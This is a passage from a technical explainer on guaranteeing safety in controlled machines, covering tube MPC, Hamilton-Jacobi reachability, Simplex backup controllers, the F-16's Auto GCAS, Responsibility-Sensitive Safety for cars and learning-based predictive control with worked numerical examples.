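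Tube model predictive control, which had taken its standard form for linear systems by 2005, leaves room for disturbances. The computer plans for a nominal state z, which is where the machine would be without disturbances. A simple feedback rule pulls the real state x back towards z. If the designer can bound the deviation e = x − z, the real machine stays inside a tube around the plan. The computer then tightens each constraint by the width of the tube.

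Take a machine whose state changes by the action plus a disturbance, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, with |w| never larger than W. The plan moves the nominal state by vₖ, and the controller applies uₖ = vₖ − 0.5eₖ. Subtracting the plan from the real motion leaves

eₖ₊₁ = 0.5eₖ + wₖ

If the deviation is at most 2W now, half of it is at most W, and the next disturbance adds at most W, so the deviation stays within 2W. If the constraint is |x| ≤ 10, the planner may use nominal states up to 10 − 2W in either direction. It must also reserve some of the actuator's range, because the correction 0.5e can be as large as W.

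| Disturbance bound W | Largest deviation | Room for the plan | Room if the feedback corrects the whole deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ±8 | ±9 |
| 4 | 8 | ±2 | ±6 |
| 5 | 10 | none: the plan must stay at 0 | ±5 |

At W = 4 the plan loses four fifths of the permitted range, and at W = 5 it cannot move at all. These losses occur even when there is no disturbance, because the bound W was fixed at the design stage. Controllers that learn their model's error can use measurements to justify a smaller W.

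The last column shows that the design, not the machine, causes the lack of room at W = 5. Correcting the whole deviation at each tick halves the tube and needs no more actuator strength. Engineers rarely correct that hard, because a high gain passes sensor noise to the actuator and can excite the unmodelled lags that destabilized the adaptive controllers of the 1980s. The comparison still raises the question of how much any controller could achieve.

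### A game against the disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the answer by treating control as a game between two players. The controller chooses actions to keep the machine away from failure, and the disturbance takes whatever values within its bound do the most harm. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) sets out the usual rule, in which the disturbance may respond to the controller's present action but not to its future ones.

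Let l(x) be the distance from state x to failure, negative once the machine has failed. The value function is

V(x) = max over controllers, min over disturbances, of the smallest l along the path from x

The value function gives the margin the controller can guarantee at the worst moment of the run. For the car in the first section, l is the distance s to the obstacle. The controller's best action is full braking, and the weakest braking within the bound is 4 m/s², so the closest approach is s − v²/8. The margin m in that example was a value function.

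The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest robust safe set. From any state in a robust invariant set that meets the constraints, the controller can keep l at or above zero forever, so V ≥ 0 there and every such set lies inside this region. If V is negative, some permitted disturbance causes a failure whatever the controller does. On the boundary, the zero level set V = 0, the controller has to take its best action.

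A computer can find V by repeated sweeps over the states. It starts with V = l and replaces each value by

V(x) ← min{ l(x), max over u, min over w, of V(next state) }

until the values stop changing. Suppose the one-dimensional machine above has an actuator that can push by at most 3 per tick against a disturbance of up to 4. At x = 10 the best action is −3, the worst disturbance is +4, and the next state is 11, which is a failure. The first sweep therefore cuts the safe states to |x| ≤ 9, the second cuts them to 8, and after eight sweeps none are left. With an actuator that can push by 4, the safe set stays at the full ±10. More generally, this machine can stay within ±10 for any W up to 10 if its actuator can match the disturbance, although the tube with the half-strength correction had no room left at 5.

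For machines that move continuously, the sweeps become a partial differential equation named after Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs. Its central term is

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The gradient ∇V points towards safer states. At each instant the controller picks the action that moves the machine furthest in that direction, while the disturbance d pushes the opposite way. In 2005 Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin showed that the solution of this equation gives exactly the states from which the disturbance can force a failure. The method doesn't require a linear model or a guess about the shape of the safe set. The solution also provides the emergency controller, which often takes an extreme action, such as full braking or full steering.

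### Outside the bound

The effect of a disturbance that exceeds the bound depends on the machine. Suppose the tube design assumes W = 1, the planned state is 8, and the real state is 10. One disturbance of 3 increases the deviation from 2 to 4 and moves the state to 12, two units past the limit of 10. If the disturbances then return to normal, the feedback halves the old deviation at each tick and the state moves back toward the limit. If they keep reaching 3, the state can reach 14. In this example, the violation grows in proportion to the error in the bound.

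An unstable machine is less able to recover from a disturbance larger than its designer allowed for. The motor of the pendulum in the first section can supply 3 newton-metres. A designer who allows for gusts of 1 newton-metre may let the pendulum rest at a lean of 0.1 radians, where the motor needs 2 newton-metres to counter gravity. A steady gust of 2 newton-metres then exceeds the 1 newton-metre the motor has left. Once the pendulum passes 0.15 radians while still moving outwards, the motor cannot bring it back even if the gust stops.

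The planning software can also fail. If the measured state already breaks a constraint, or a disturbance has pushed the machine somewhere from which every plan breaks one, the optimisation has no solution and the computer has no action to send. Mballo and colleagues describe the common remedy, slack variables, which let the planner break a constraint subject to a large penalty. The planner can then always produce a plan, but that plan may take the machine outside its limits.

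### What the caution costs, and ways to get some back

The pendulum also shows how conservative a standard design can be. Wabersich and colleagues built a safe set for it with the standard tools of a linear regulator and an ellipse around the upright position. Their numbers imply that the ellipse covers about 17 per cent of the angles and speeds that the constraints permit. The largest possible safe set covers about 49 per cent, so the simple design excludes nearly two thirds of the states it could safely use. At rest, it allows a lean of only 0.07 radians, although the motor can hold the pendulum at 0.15.

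That calculation includes no disturbance, so the loss comes entirely from the regulator and the shape of the set, and an exact reachability computation would remove it. Guarding against a bounded disturbance causes a further loss that even the best possible controller cannot avoid. Allowing for gusts of 1 newton-metre cuts the largest safe lean by a third, from 0.15 to 0.1 radians. The half-kilometre following distance that Koopman and colleagues calculated for a car on ice also comes from allowing for the worst case.

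A designer can recover some of this by accepting a small probability of violation. In the tube example with W = 4, the deviation gets close to 8 only if the disturbance stays near full strength in the same direction for many ticks in a row. If the disturbance is independent at each tick and equally likely to take any value between −4 and 4, the deviation exceeds 6 at only one tick in 288. Accepting that risk lets the plan go up to 4 instead of 2, which doubles its room.

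For a controller that runs ten times a second, one tick in 288 is about twice a minute. This rate depends on the disturbance's distribution as well as its bound. If the disturbance takes only the values −4 and +4, at random, the bound of 4 still holds, but the deviation rises above 6 at one tick in eight. A probabilistic constraint therefore needs a model of the distribution, which is harder to establish than the disturbance's largest value.

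Mballo and colleagues soften some constraints but still assume the worst-case disturbance. They point out that many limits exist to prevent wear, not disaster. A helicopter pilot making a forced landing, for example, may have good reason to exceed the engine's torque limit for a few seconds. In their method, the designer classifies each constraint as hard or soft and sets a budget Q, the total time the machine may spend violating soft ones. The method then computes every state from which the machine can reach its target without breaking a hard constraint or exceeding the budget, under any disturbance within the assumed bound.

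This budget holds in every run, not just on average as in reinforcement learning. With Q = 0 the method gives the ordinary safe set, and a larger Q can only add states. The gain is greatest when a hard and a soft constraint conflict, because the ordinary method may then find few or no safe starting states. Mballo and colleagues apply the method in simulation to a fixed-wing aircraft making an emergency descent in wind after losing its engine.

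The method adds a state variable to track the remaining budget. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an extra state variable adds a lot of computation.

### Six dimensions

The sweeps need a value for every point on a grid covering all combinations of the state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and four need 100 million. Six need 10¹² (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026, *HJ-Gauss*), which take up 4 terabytes of memory at four bytes per value. The usual model of a quadcopter has 12 variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate) and would need 10²⁴ points.

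Computing time grows even faster than memory, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by 64 and the computing time by 128.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, called this exponential growth the method's main challenge, and the number of state variables it can handle in practice has hardly changed since. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, put the limit at six on standard hardware. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at five or six, with computation taking seconds to minutes. Even five variables require compromises. For a small car on a race track, Wang and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points that distinguishes only 13 speeds and 17 turning rates.

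Engineers can sometimes split a machine into smaller subsystems and solve each separately, which is exact if the subsystems are only loosely coupled. They can also follow whole sets of states forward in time, approximating each set by a simple shape such as a box or ellipsoid. For some shapes, the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of variables. This method checks a given controller instead of finding the largest safe set, and the approximation errors can accumulate. Neural networks can approximate V in more dimensions, but a designer then has to establish separately that the approximation is safe.

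Graphics processors have made problems with few variables very fast to solve. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves a three-variable pursuit game in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation card. The game comes from a 2005 paper that Bayen co-wrote. A four-variable game takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, and 0.22 seconds with 51. At these speeds a robot could recompute its safe set whenever its disturbance bound changed, whereas earlier systems mostly looked up a precomputed set that had taken minutes or hours to produce. But Weekly and Bayen treat four variables as their ceiling because computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they write that "we only move the constants".

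Their checks also show how much a coarse grid can affect the result. In the four-variable game, their program's unsafe set was more than 7 per cent smaller than the standard reference program's. The two programs smoothed the solution and treated the edge of the grid differently, and when those choices were matched, their results agreed to within 0.6 per cent. An unsafe set that is too small omits some dangerous states, so a controller would treat them as safe. The mathematical guarantee applies to the solution that the programs approach as the grid gets finer, but a robot has to use a grid coarse enough to compute in time.

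Other recent work avoids the grid. The Hopf formula turns the value at a single state into an optimisation problem, so a computer needs to evaluate V only at the machine's current state. The usual form of the formula requires the term H not to depend on the state, which rules out most nonlinear machines. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) proposes a change of coordinates that makes H independent of the state in a nonlinear game, and notes that earlier nonlinear uses of the formula often lacked rigorous guarantees. According to Weekly and Bayen, some recent methods do have guarantees in many dimensions. These methods linearise the machine, bound the resulting error, and treat it as an additional disturbance chosen by the adversary. This makes the computed safe set smaller than the true one.

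The largest claims are for methods based on random sampling. Molu and colleagues add a little artificial diffusion to the equation and hold one of its coefficients fixed. A logarithmic substitution then turns it into the heat equation, whose solution at any point can be estimated by averaging over random samples around that point. They then update the coefficient and repeat the process. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of variables, and they run the method on a 45-dimensional game between rockets.

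In that game the successive answers almost stopped changing, which shows that the procedure settled but not that its answer was right. Molu and colleagues note that the limit is not in general the true solution, and they derive an error bound that is looser where the coefficient varies quickly. In games small enough to check against a grid, the relative errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. In the example they plot, the errors are largest near the edge of the region from which capture is unavoidable, which is where a safety filter would have to decide whether to intervene.

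## Backup controllers in aircraft and cars, from the 1990s

Nobody can compute the largest safe set for a machine with a dozen state variables, but an engineer can often find a simple controller that would recover the machine from many of its states. By 1995, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had built a software architecture called Simplex around this idea.

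Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted to make it safer to upgrade the software that runs factories. Their 1995 paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describes a plant that refused a process improvement already proven in a pilot plant, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change it had stopped production. Critical systems usually ran several copies of a program for protection and followed the majority, but this does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them, however good the new version is. If they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version takes over the system.

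Sha and colleagues instead let two controllers produce different outputs, as long as both meet the same safety requirements. One of their comparisons is an airliner's oxygen mask, which works quite differently from the pressurised cabin, though either can keep a passenger alive. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the architecture on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a process that coats surfaces with thin films.

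### Switching while the backup can still recover

A Simplex system has a capable primary controller that nobody has verified and a simple backup controller that somebody has. Its designer works out a recovery region R, the states from which the backup can keep the machine within its constraints forever. At each tick the switching logic predicts where the primary's proposed action would take the machine:

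x′ = F(x, u_primary);  apply u_primary if x′ is in R, otherwise apply u_backup

Here F is the dynamics model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) shows that a machine that starts in R stays there, because the logic checks every action before accepting it and the backup controller keeps the machine in R.

As with the safety filter in the first section, the proof doesn't depend on how the primary works, so engineers can replace the primary without redoing the proof. They still have to trust F, the measured state, the backup and the switch. If disturbances are possible, the logic must check every next state that the disturbance bound allows.

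Lui Sha gave the idea its best-known form in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with an example in which engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list without adding or removing anything, then check that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

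In control, unlike in sorting, there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is right. Sha therefore has the switch check only whether the command leads to a state from which the backup can recover. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. He writes that the aircraft should stay within the range of flight conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise, to get the benefit of both.

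The backup must also be independent of the primary inside the computer. A faulty program that overwrites the backup's memory, or uses up the processor time the backup needs, invalidates the proof even if it never outputs a bad action. Sha therefore asks designers to verify that the backup is protected and runs on time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this to learned components. They run under one operating system, while the safety-critical functions run in a separate, protected domain on the same chip. A hypervisor, a layer of software below both, keeps them apart.

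### How much freedom the backup allows

The primary controller is unrestricted inside R, so the size of R determines how much of its ability the machine can use. Suppose the car from the first section is 50 m from an obstacle. If the backup brakes at 4 m/s², the car can be travelling at up to 20 m/s at that point. If the designer chooses a gentler backup that brakes at 2 m/s², the limit falls to 14.1 m/s, even though the primary, the car and the road are the same.

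The designer's description of R can also make it smaller than necessary, as the ellipse did for the pendulum. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass on a damped spring whose position and speed must each stay between −1 and 1. A standard stability calculation yields an ellipse that is safe under the backup and covers about 69 per cent of the permitted states. The backup can recover from about 94 per cent, so a switch that relies on the ellipse would override the primary unnecessarily in about a quarter of the permitted states.

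Simulating the backup while the machine runs can regain much of this. Before accepting an action, the computer predicts the backup's whole recovery from the next state. It accepts the action if the recovery breaks no constraint and ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as the ellipse. This method suits machines whose full recovery region nobody can compute in advance, and it copes better with changing surroundings. However, a longer prediction is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

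The simulated version also does not require the backup itself to be verified. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the backup only has to propose a rescue, which a checker then tests. If the backup fails to find one at the next time step, the machine can follow the last rescue that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network, as long as the checker and the final safe set are sound.

*An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025) enlarges the region differently, starting with one proved safe in advance and running further proofs during operation to extend it where the machine actually goes. Its case studies include autonomous driving on a race track. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design the backup controller itself to make the region large. They also require the backup to correct the machine's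 course by a deadline, a requirement they say existing design methods leave out.

None of this helps if the machine changes. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that Simplex was designed to handle software failures. A physical failure, such as a damaged control surface, changes the dynamics, so the backup may no longer be able to rescue the machine from states in R. RSimplex is meant to handle both kinds of failure at once. A new obstacle inside R causes a similar problem by making some of R's states unsafe.

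### Pulling up at the last moment

The most convincing use of a backup controller is on fighter aircraft, where the pilot is the primary controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

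Auto GCAS continually simulates the recovery it would fly to avoid hitting the ground, as Skoog (2009) describes in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The computer scans a stored map of terrain heights ahead of the aircraft and reduces it to a profile, keeping the highest point at each distance. It then predicts the path of a recovery consisting of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at 5 g and a climb. If that path, with its safety buffers, would touch the profile, the autopilot takes over and flies the recovery. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

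On the F-16 the system has only this one manoeuvre. A computer could plan a better escape for each valley, but engineers can test a single manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots learn the same one. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots more favourable to the system.

The designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that preventing collisions, the system's purpose, came last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. One pilot in a study during development thought that a single false fly-up (the system's recovery maneuver) would probably be enough to make a pilot switch it off.

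To decide how late the system could intervene, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull out when they felt they had to. They chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds based on the pilots' responses and ratings. An intervention is not considered a nuisance if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have made it too late, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Time is a better measure than height because the height lost in 1.5 seconds depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft lost at least 900 feet a second on average, or about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. In a shallow descent, it might lose a tenth of that.

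Because of this ranking, the system will not prevent every crash. It does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. It also does not intervene when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection, or turn the system off.

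Skoog counts more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of testing on one experimental F-16, which the system saved from a real crash in 1995. For the version that went into service, Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 flights without a failure. If those fly-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 560, with 95 per cent confidence. But they were planned tests, and the crews started with generous margins and reduced them step by step.

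*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, also says that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. A list of saves cannot confirm the 98 per cent figure because it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent or was switched off for. The saves themselves are hard to dispute, however, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would not have pulled up.

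The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Air Force technicians were still servicing it on F-16s in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

### Certifying the backup instead of the network

Aviation engineers call this family of methods run-time assurance, and it attracts them because aircraft certification is so strict. Hobbs and colleagues cite a requirement that the most serious failures on commercial aircraft be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flying alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead reach such figures by analysing the design. They cannot yet do this for a large neural network, but they can for a backup controller that performs a roll and a pull-up.

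In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for this approach on unmanned aircraft. As in Simplex, an unverified function flies the aircraft, a monitor checks for imminent violations, and a switch selects one of several recovery functions. The monitor, the switch and the recovery functions must be verified instead. A 2021 revision also allows filters that adjust an action instead of switching controllers.

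An aircraft with several recovery functions needs a rule for which one acts first. It may be about to hit the ground and also about to enter a no-fly zone, and the climb that avoids the ground can take it into the zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that handles the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, and so may cross a less critical boundary. A single integrated recovery function can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

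Regulators have been more cautious than the standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates components that are frozen after training from components that continue to learn in service, and the European agency's guidance of the same year covers only the first kind. Run-time assurance does not exempt frozen components from approval either. A primary controller that the backup constantly has to override is useless even if it never crashes, and Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance adds confidence but does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

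### Keeping a distance on the road

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of driving rules that Koopman and colleagues later examined. Its central formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

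The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as b_max. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during a response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If d is negative, no gap is needed.

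A car closer than d must brake at b_min or harder, so RSS works as a backup controller whose recovery region is given by a formula. The designer chooses four numbers in the formula, ρ, a, b_min and b_max. In the table, both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is one second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking values vary. The last column shows how many 5-metre cars per hour could use a lane at that spacing.

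| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 12 m/s² | 64.8 m | 1,030 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 26.3 m | 2,300 |

Drivers who keep the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend would be 40 m apart, which gives 1,600 cars an hour. The cautious settings give a flow well below that. They also leave gaps that other drivers will move into, and the car has to brake each time to restore its distance.

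The optimistic settings carry the risk described in the first section. If a car keeps the 36.3 m gap on the assumption that it can brake at 6 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², it hits the stopped car in front at 12.7 m/s (46 km/h).

The RSS guarantee is also limited to collisions that the car itself would cause, so a car that obeys every rule can still be hit from behind. The guarantee holds only as long as others behave within the assumed limits.

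### Rule-based and learned planners

Whether a car needs an untrusted network depends on how well the simple alternative drives. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, and the networks did poorly against a rule-based planner. That planner follows the centre of the lane. It generates a handful of candidate paths at different speeds and offsets, simulates each one and picks the best. If the best path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner makes an emergency stop.

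The rule-based planner beat the learned planners in closed-loop simulation, where each action changes what happens next. It did badly in open-loop tests, which only compare a planned path with what the human driver did, while the learned planners did well. Matching a human driver from moment to moment was evidently a poor predictor of driving well. The comparison somewhat favoured the rule-based planner, because it scored its candidates by much the same criteria as the benchmark and most of the recorded driving was routine.

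In *PLUTO* (2024), Cheng, Chen and Chen reported a learned planner that narrowly outscored the previous top planner with traffic replayed from recordings, but only when a rule-based step chose among the network's proposals. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation and came within about two points out of a hundred of that earlier planner. By then, choosing between rules and learning looked less important than working out how to combine them.

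### What the companies have built

Recent vehicles combine a learned driving system with a separate safeguard. In January 2026 the chip maker Nvidia described its software for a new Mercedes-Benz as an end-to-end network, trained to go from camera images to a driving path, running in parallel with a conventional system that acts as a safeguard. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, wrote in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that a separate onboard layer validates the paths its network generates.

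These designs resemble Simplex, but its proof applies to them only if the switch checks whether the backup could still recover after the proposed action. A switch based on the network's confidence, or on whether a path looks reasonable, may hand over too late for any backup to help. The proof also depends on reliable perception, which is harder to ensure. Auto GCAS gets its terrain from a stored map, whereas a car has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, and it uses neural networks to do so. If the main controller and the safeguard rely on the same perception system and it misses a pedestrian, the safeguard will approve a path through that person.

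The best safety evidence comes from Waymo's operations. The company reports that its cars drove 127 million miles without a driver up to September 2025, and had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the service is safer than human driving, even though Waymo compiled the figures. It doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the validating layer, because the network, the sensors, the choice of streets and the staff who assist the cars remotely also affect the crash rate. Measuring the layer's contribution would require knowing how often it intervened and what would have happened otherwise. The Mercedes system tests the idea less well, because a human driver supervises it and is the final backup.

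### When the backup does harm

Even when both controllers work, the system can switch between them many times a second near the edge of R, a fault engineers call chatter. The safety proof still holds, but the rapid switching wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Designers reduce chatter by keeping the backup active until the machine is well inside R again. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

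In a car, the jolt itself can be dangerous. Suppose the safety layer brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, at 20 m/s, with another car 20 m behind. The driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the second stops in time. If the first brakes at 8 m/s², the second hits it at 10 m/s. A stronger backup gives the network more freedom on the road ahead but makes every false alarm more dangerous to the people behind.

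Every backup controller also needs a safe state to bring the machine to. Hobbs and colleagues list the usual choices: an aircraft can circle, a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit, and a ground vehicle can come to rest in a safe location. A robot on a bench can just stop. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway satisfies the equations because it will stay where it is, but other traffic makes it unsafe. Stopping can also cause problems away from motorways. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the jams.

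A worse case occurred in the same city in October 2023. Another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and carried out the programmed response of pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here staying still would have been far safer. The software had both options and selected one using a wrong estimate of the state.

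## Learning the model's error while keeping a bound, from 2010

The recovery region of a backup controller depends on a model and a disturbance bound that engineers fix before the machine runs. Once it is running, a computer can check both by comparing the state the model predicted with the state that followed at each time step. The difference measures the model's error. Around 2010, researchers began to design controllers that learn from these measurements and still have a proof of safety.

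### Two models side by side

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, gave the controller two models of the same machine. One is linear, has a bound on its error and never changes. The other adds a learned correction, which can change at every tick. The real machine moves as

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + g(xₖ, uₖ),  with g(xₖ, uₖ) always in the set W

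The matrices A and B are the engineer's model, g is everything that model leaves out, and W is the disturbance bound. The learned model replaces g with an estimate. Aswani and colleagues call this estimate an oracle, a computer science term for a black box whose outputs one can use without knowing how it computes them.

The controller is a form of tube model predictive control. For each sequence of actions it considers, it uses the learned model to predict performance, such as energy use, and the fixed model to check that the machine and the tube around its path stay within the constraints. It then chooses the sequence with the best predicted performance among those that pass the check.

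A one-dimensional machine shows what happens when the learning goes wrong. Its next state is the current state plus the action plus a disturbance between −1 and 1, and the state must stay within ±10. A planner that looks one step ahead must therefore keep the planned state, which excludes the disturbance, within ±9. In this example, the target is 8 and the actual disturbance is a constant 0.8.

| Learned correction | Planned state | Real state |
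|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing learned) | 8 | 8.8 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 7.2 | 8 |
| 5 (far too large) | 3 | 3.8 |
| −5 (wrong direction) | 9, although the learned model favours 13 | 9.8 |

The two bad corrections leave the machine well away from its target, and it would have done better without learning. But it stays within 10 because the limit of 9 doesn't depend on the learned correction.

Aswani and colleagues prove the same for longer plans. If a permitted plan exists now, one will exist at the next tick too, because the controller can reuse the rest of the old plan and finish with the simple feedback rule. The proof holds for any correction, even one from a neural network that has learned nothing useful, provided that W contains the real error and the sensors measure the whole state.

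Aswani and colleagues keep the learned model out of the safety check because, they argue, nobody has shown it to be more accurate than the fixed model. If the fixed model can be off by 1 and the learned correction can be as large as 1, the learned model can be off by 2. A planner that used the learned model for safety, without evidence that the correction was right, would need a wider margin than one that used the fixed model.

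They tested the design on a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, where a statistical filter learned corrections to A and B in flight. The drone settled faster and overshot less than with ordinary linear predictive control, and it caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it. In the test most relevant to safety, they deliberately made the filter unstable so it would learn wrong values, and the controller still kept the drone from crashing into the ground.

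The same method controlled the heating and cooling of a single room, using up to 30 per cent less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70 per cent less on cooler days. In a seven-floor university building, it saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day. Neither comparison separates the benefit of learning from the benefit of planning ahead, but a simulation of a jet engine's compressor does. In that simulation, the controller with the learned correction reached its operating point sooner than linear predictive control and performed as well as a controller that had the true nonlinear equations. It took 0.9 seconds to compute each step, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 seconds for the other two.

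If the machine's motions vary enough, the controller's actions converge to those it would take if it used the true dynamics to predict performance. Even then, its limits stay as tight as they were at the start, because W never changes.

### Letting the data move the limits

In the tube example from the section on worst-case design, cutting the disturbance bound W from 4 to 2 would widen the planner's range from ±2 to ±6. A thousand measured disturbances below 2 would not justify the cut by themselves, because the machine may not have been near the states where the disturbance is larger. The designer needs a bound that also covers states the machine has not visited.

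A Gaussian process provides one. From the measurements it computes, for every state x, a best estimate m(x) of the model's error and a spread s(x). The spread is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. The controller then relies on

|e(x) − m(x)| ≤ b · s(x)

where e(x) is the true error and b sets the level of confidence. It adds m(x) to its model and guards only against what is left. The disturbance bound becomes narrow where the machine has been and stays wide elsewhere.

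The designer has to supply a kernel, a formula for how similar the errors at two states are. Its most important number is a length scale, the distance over which the error can change substantially. Suppose a drone has an exact measurement of the error at one height, and errors are typically around 1 m/s² in size. At a height 20 cm away, the spread is 0.2 m/s² if the designer chose a length scale of 1 m, and 0.8 m/s² if the designer chose 20 cm. With b = 2, the controller guards against ±0.4 m/s² in the first case and ±1.6 m/s² in the second, a fourfold difference that comes entirely from the designer's assumption.

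The mathematical guarantee depends on such an assumption too. In a widely used version from 2017, the bound holds at every state at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

b = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

Here R describes the size of the measurement noise, and γ measures how much could be learned about a function from the data under the chosen kernel. B is an upper limit on the complexity of the true error function, which grows as the function gets larger or changes more abruptly than is typical for the kernel. The designer must state B in advance because no finite set of measurements can establish it. A function can pass through every measured point and still spike between two of them.

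A Gaussian process still requires prior knowledge, but the designer states how quickly the model's error can vary instead of how large it can be. This is often easier to justify, since an engineer may be confident that air forces change smoothly with height without knowing how strong they are. In practice, however, designers often fit the length scale to the same data, so the guarantee depends on a number with no independent justification. Schoellig and colleagues similarly warn about Bayesian linear regression, a simpler method that builds the error from functions the designer chooses. If those functions are wrong, the method underestimates its uncertainty.

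In 2019 a group at ETH Zurich used a Gaussian process in the predictive controller of a full-size driverless race car. A simple model predicted the car's motion, and the Gaussian process learned that model's error during the drive from a store of 300 selected measurements. The planner took the remaining uncertainty into account. Lap times fell by 10 per cent. To plan in real time, such controllers only approximate how uncertainty grows over the predicted time steps, so their stated probability of staying on the track is also approximate.

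### A drone that began by falling

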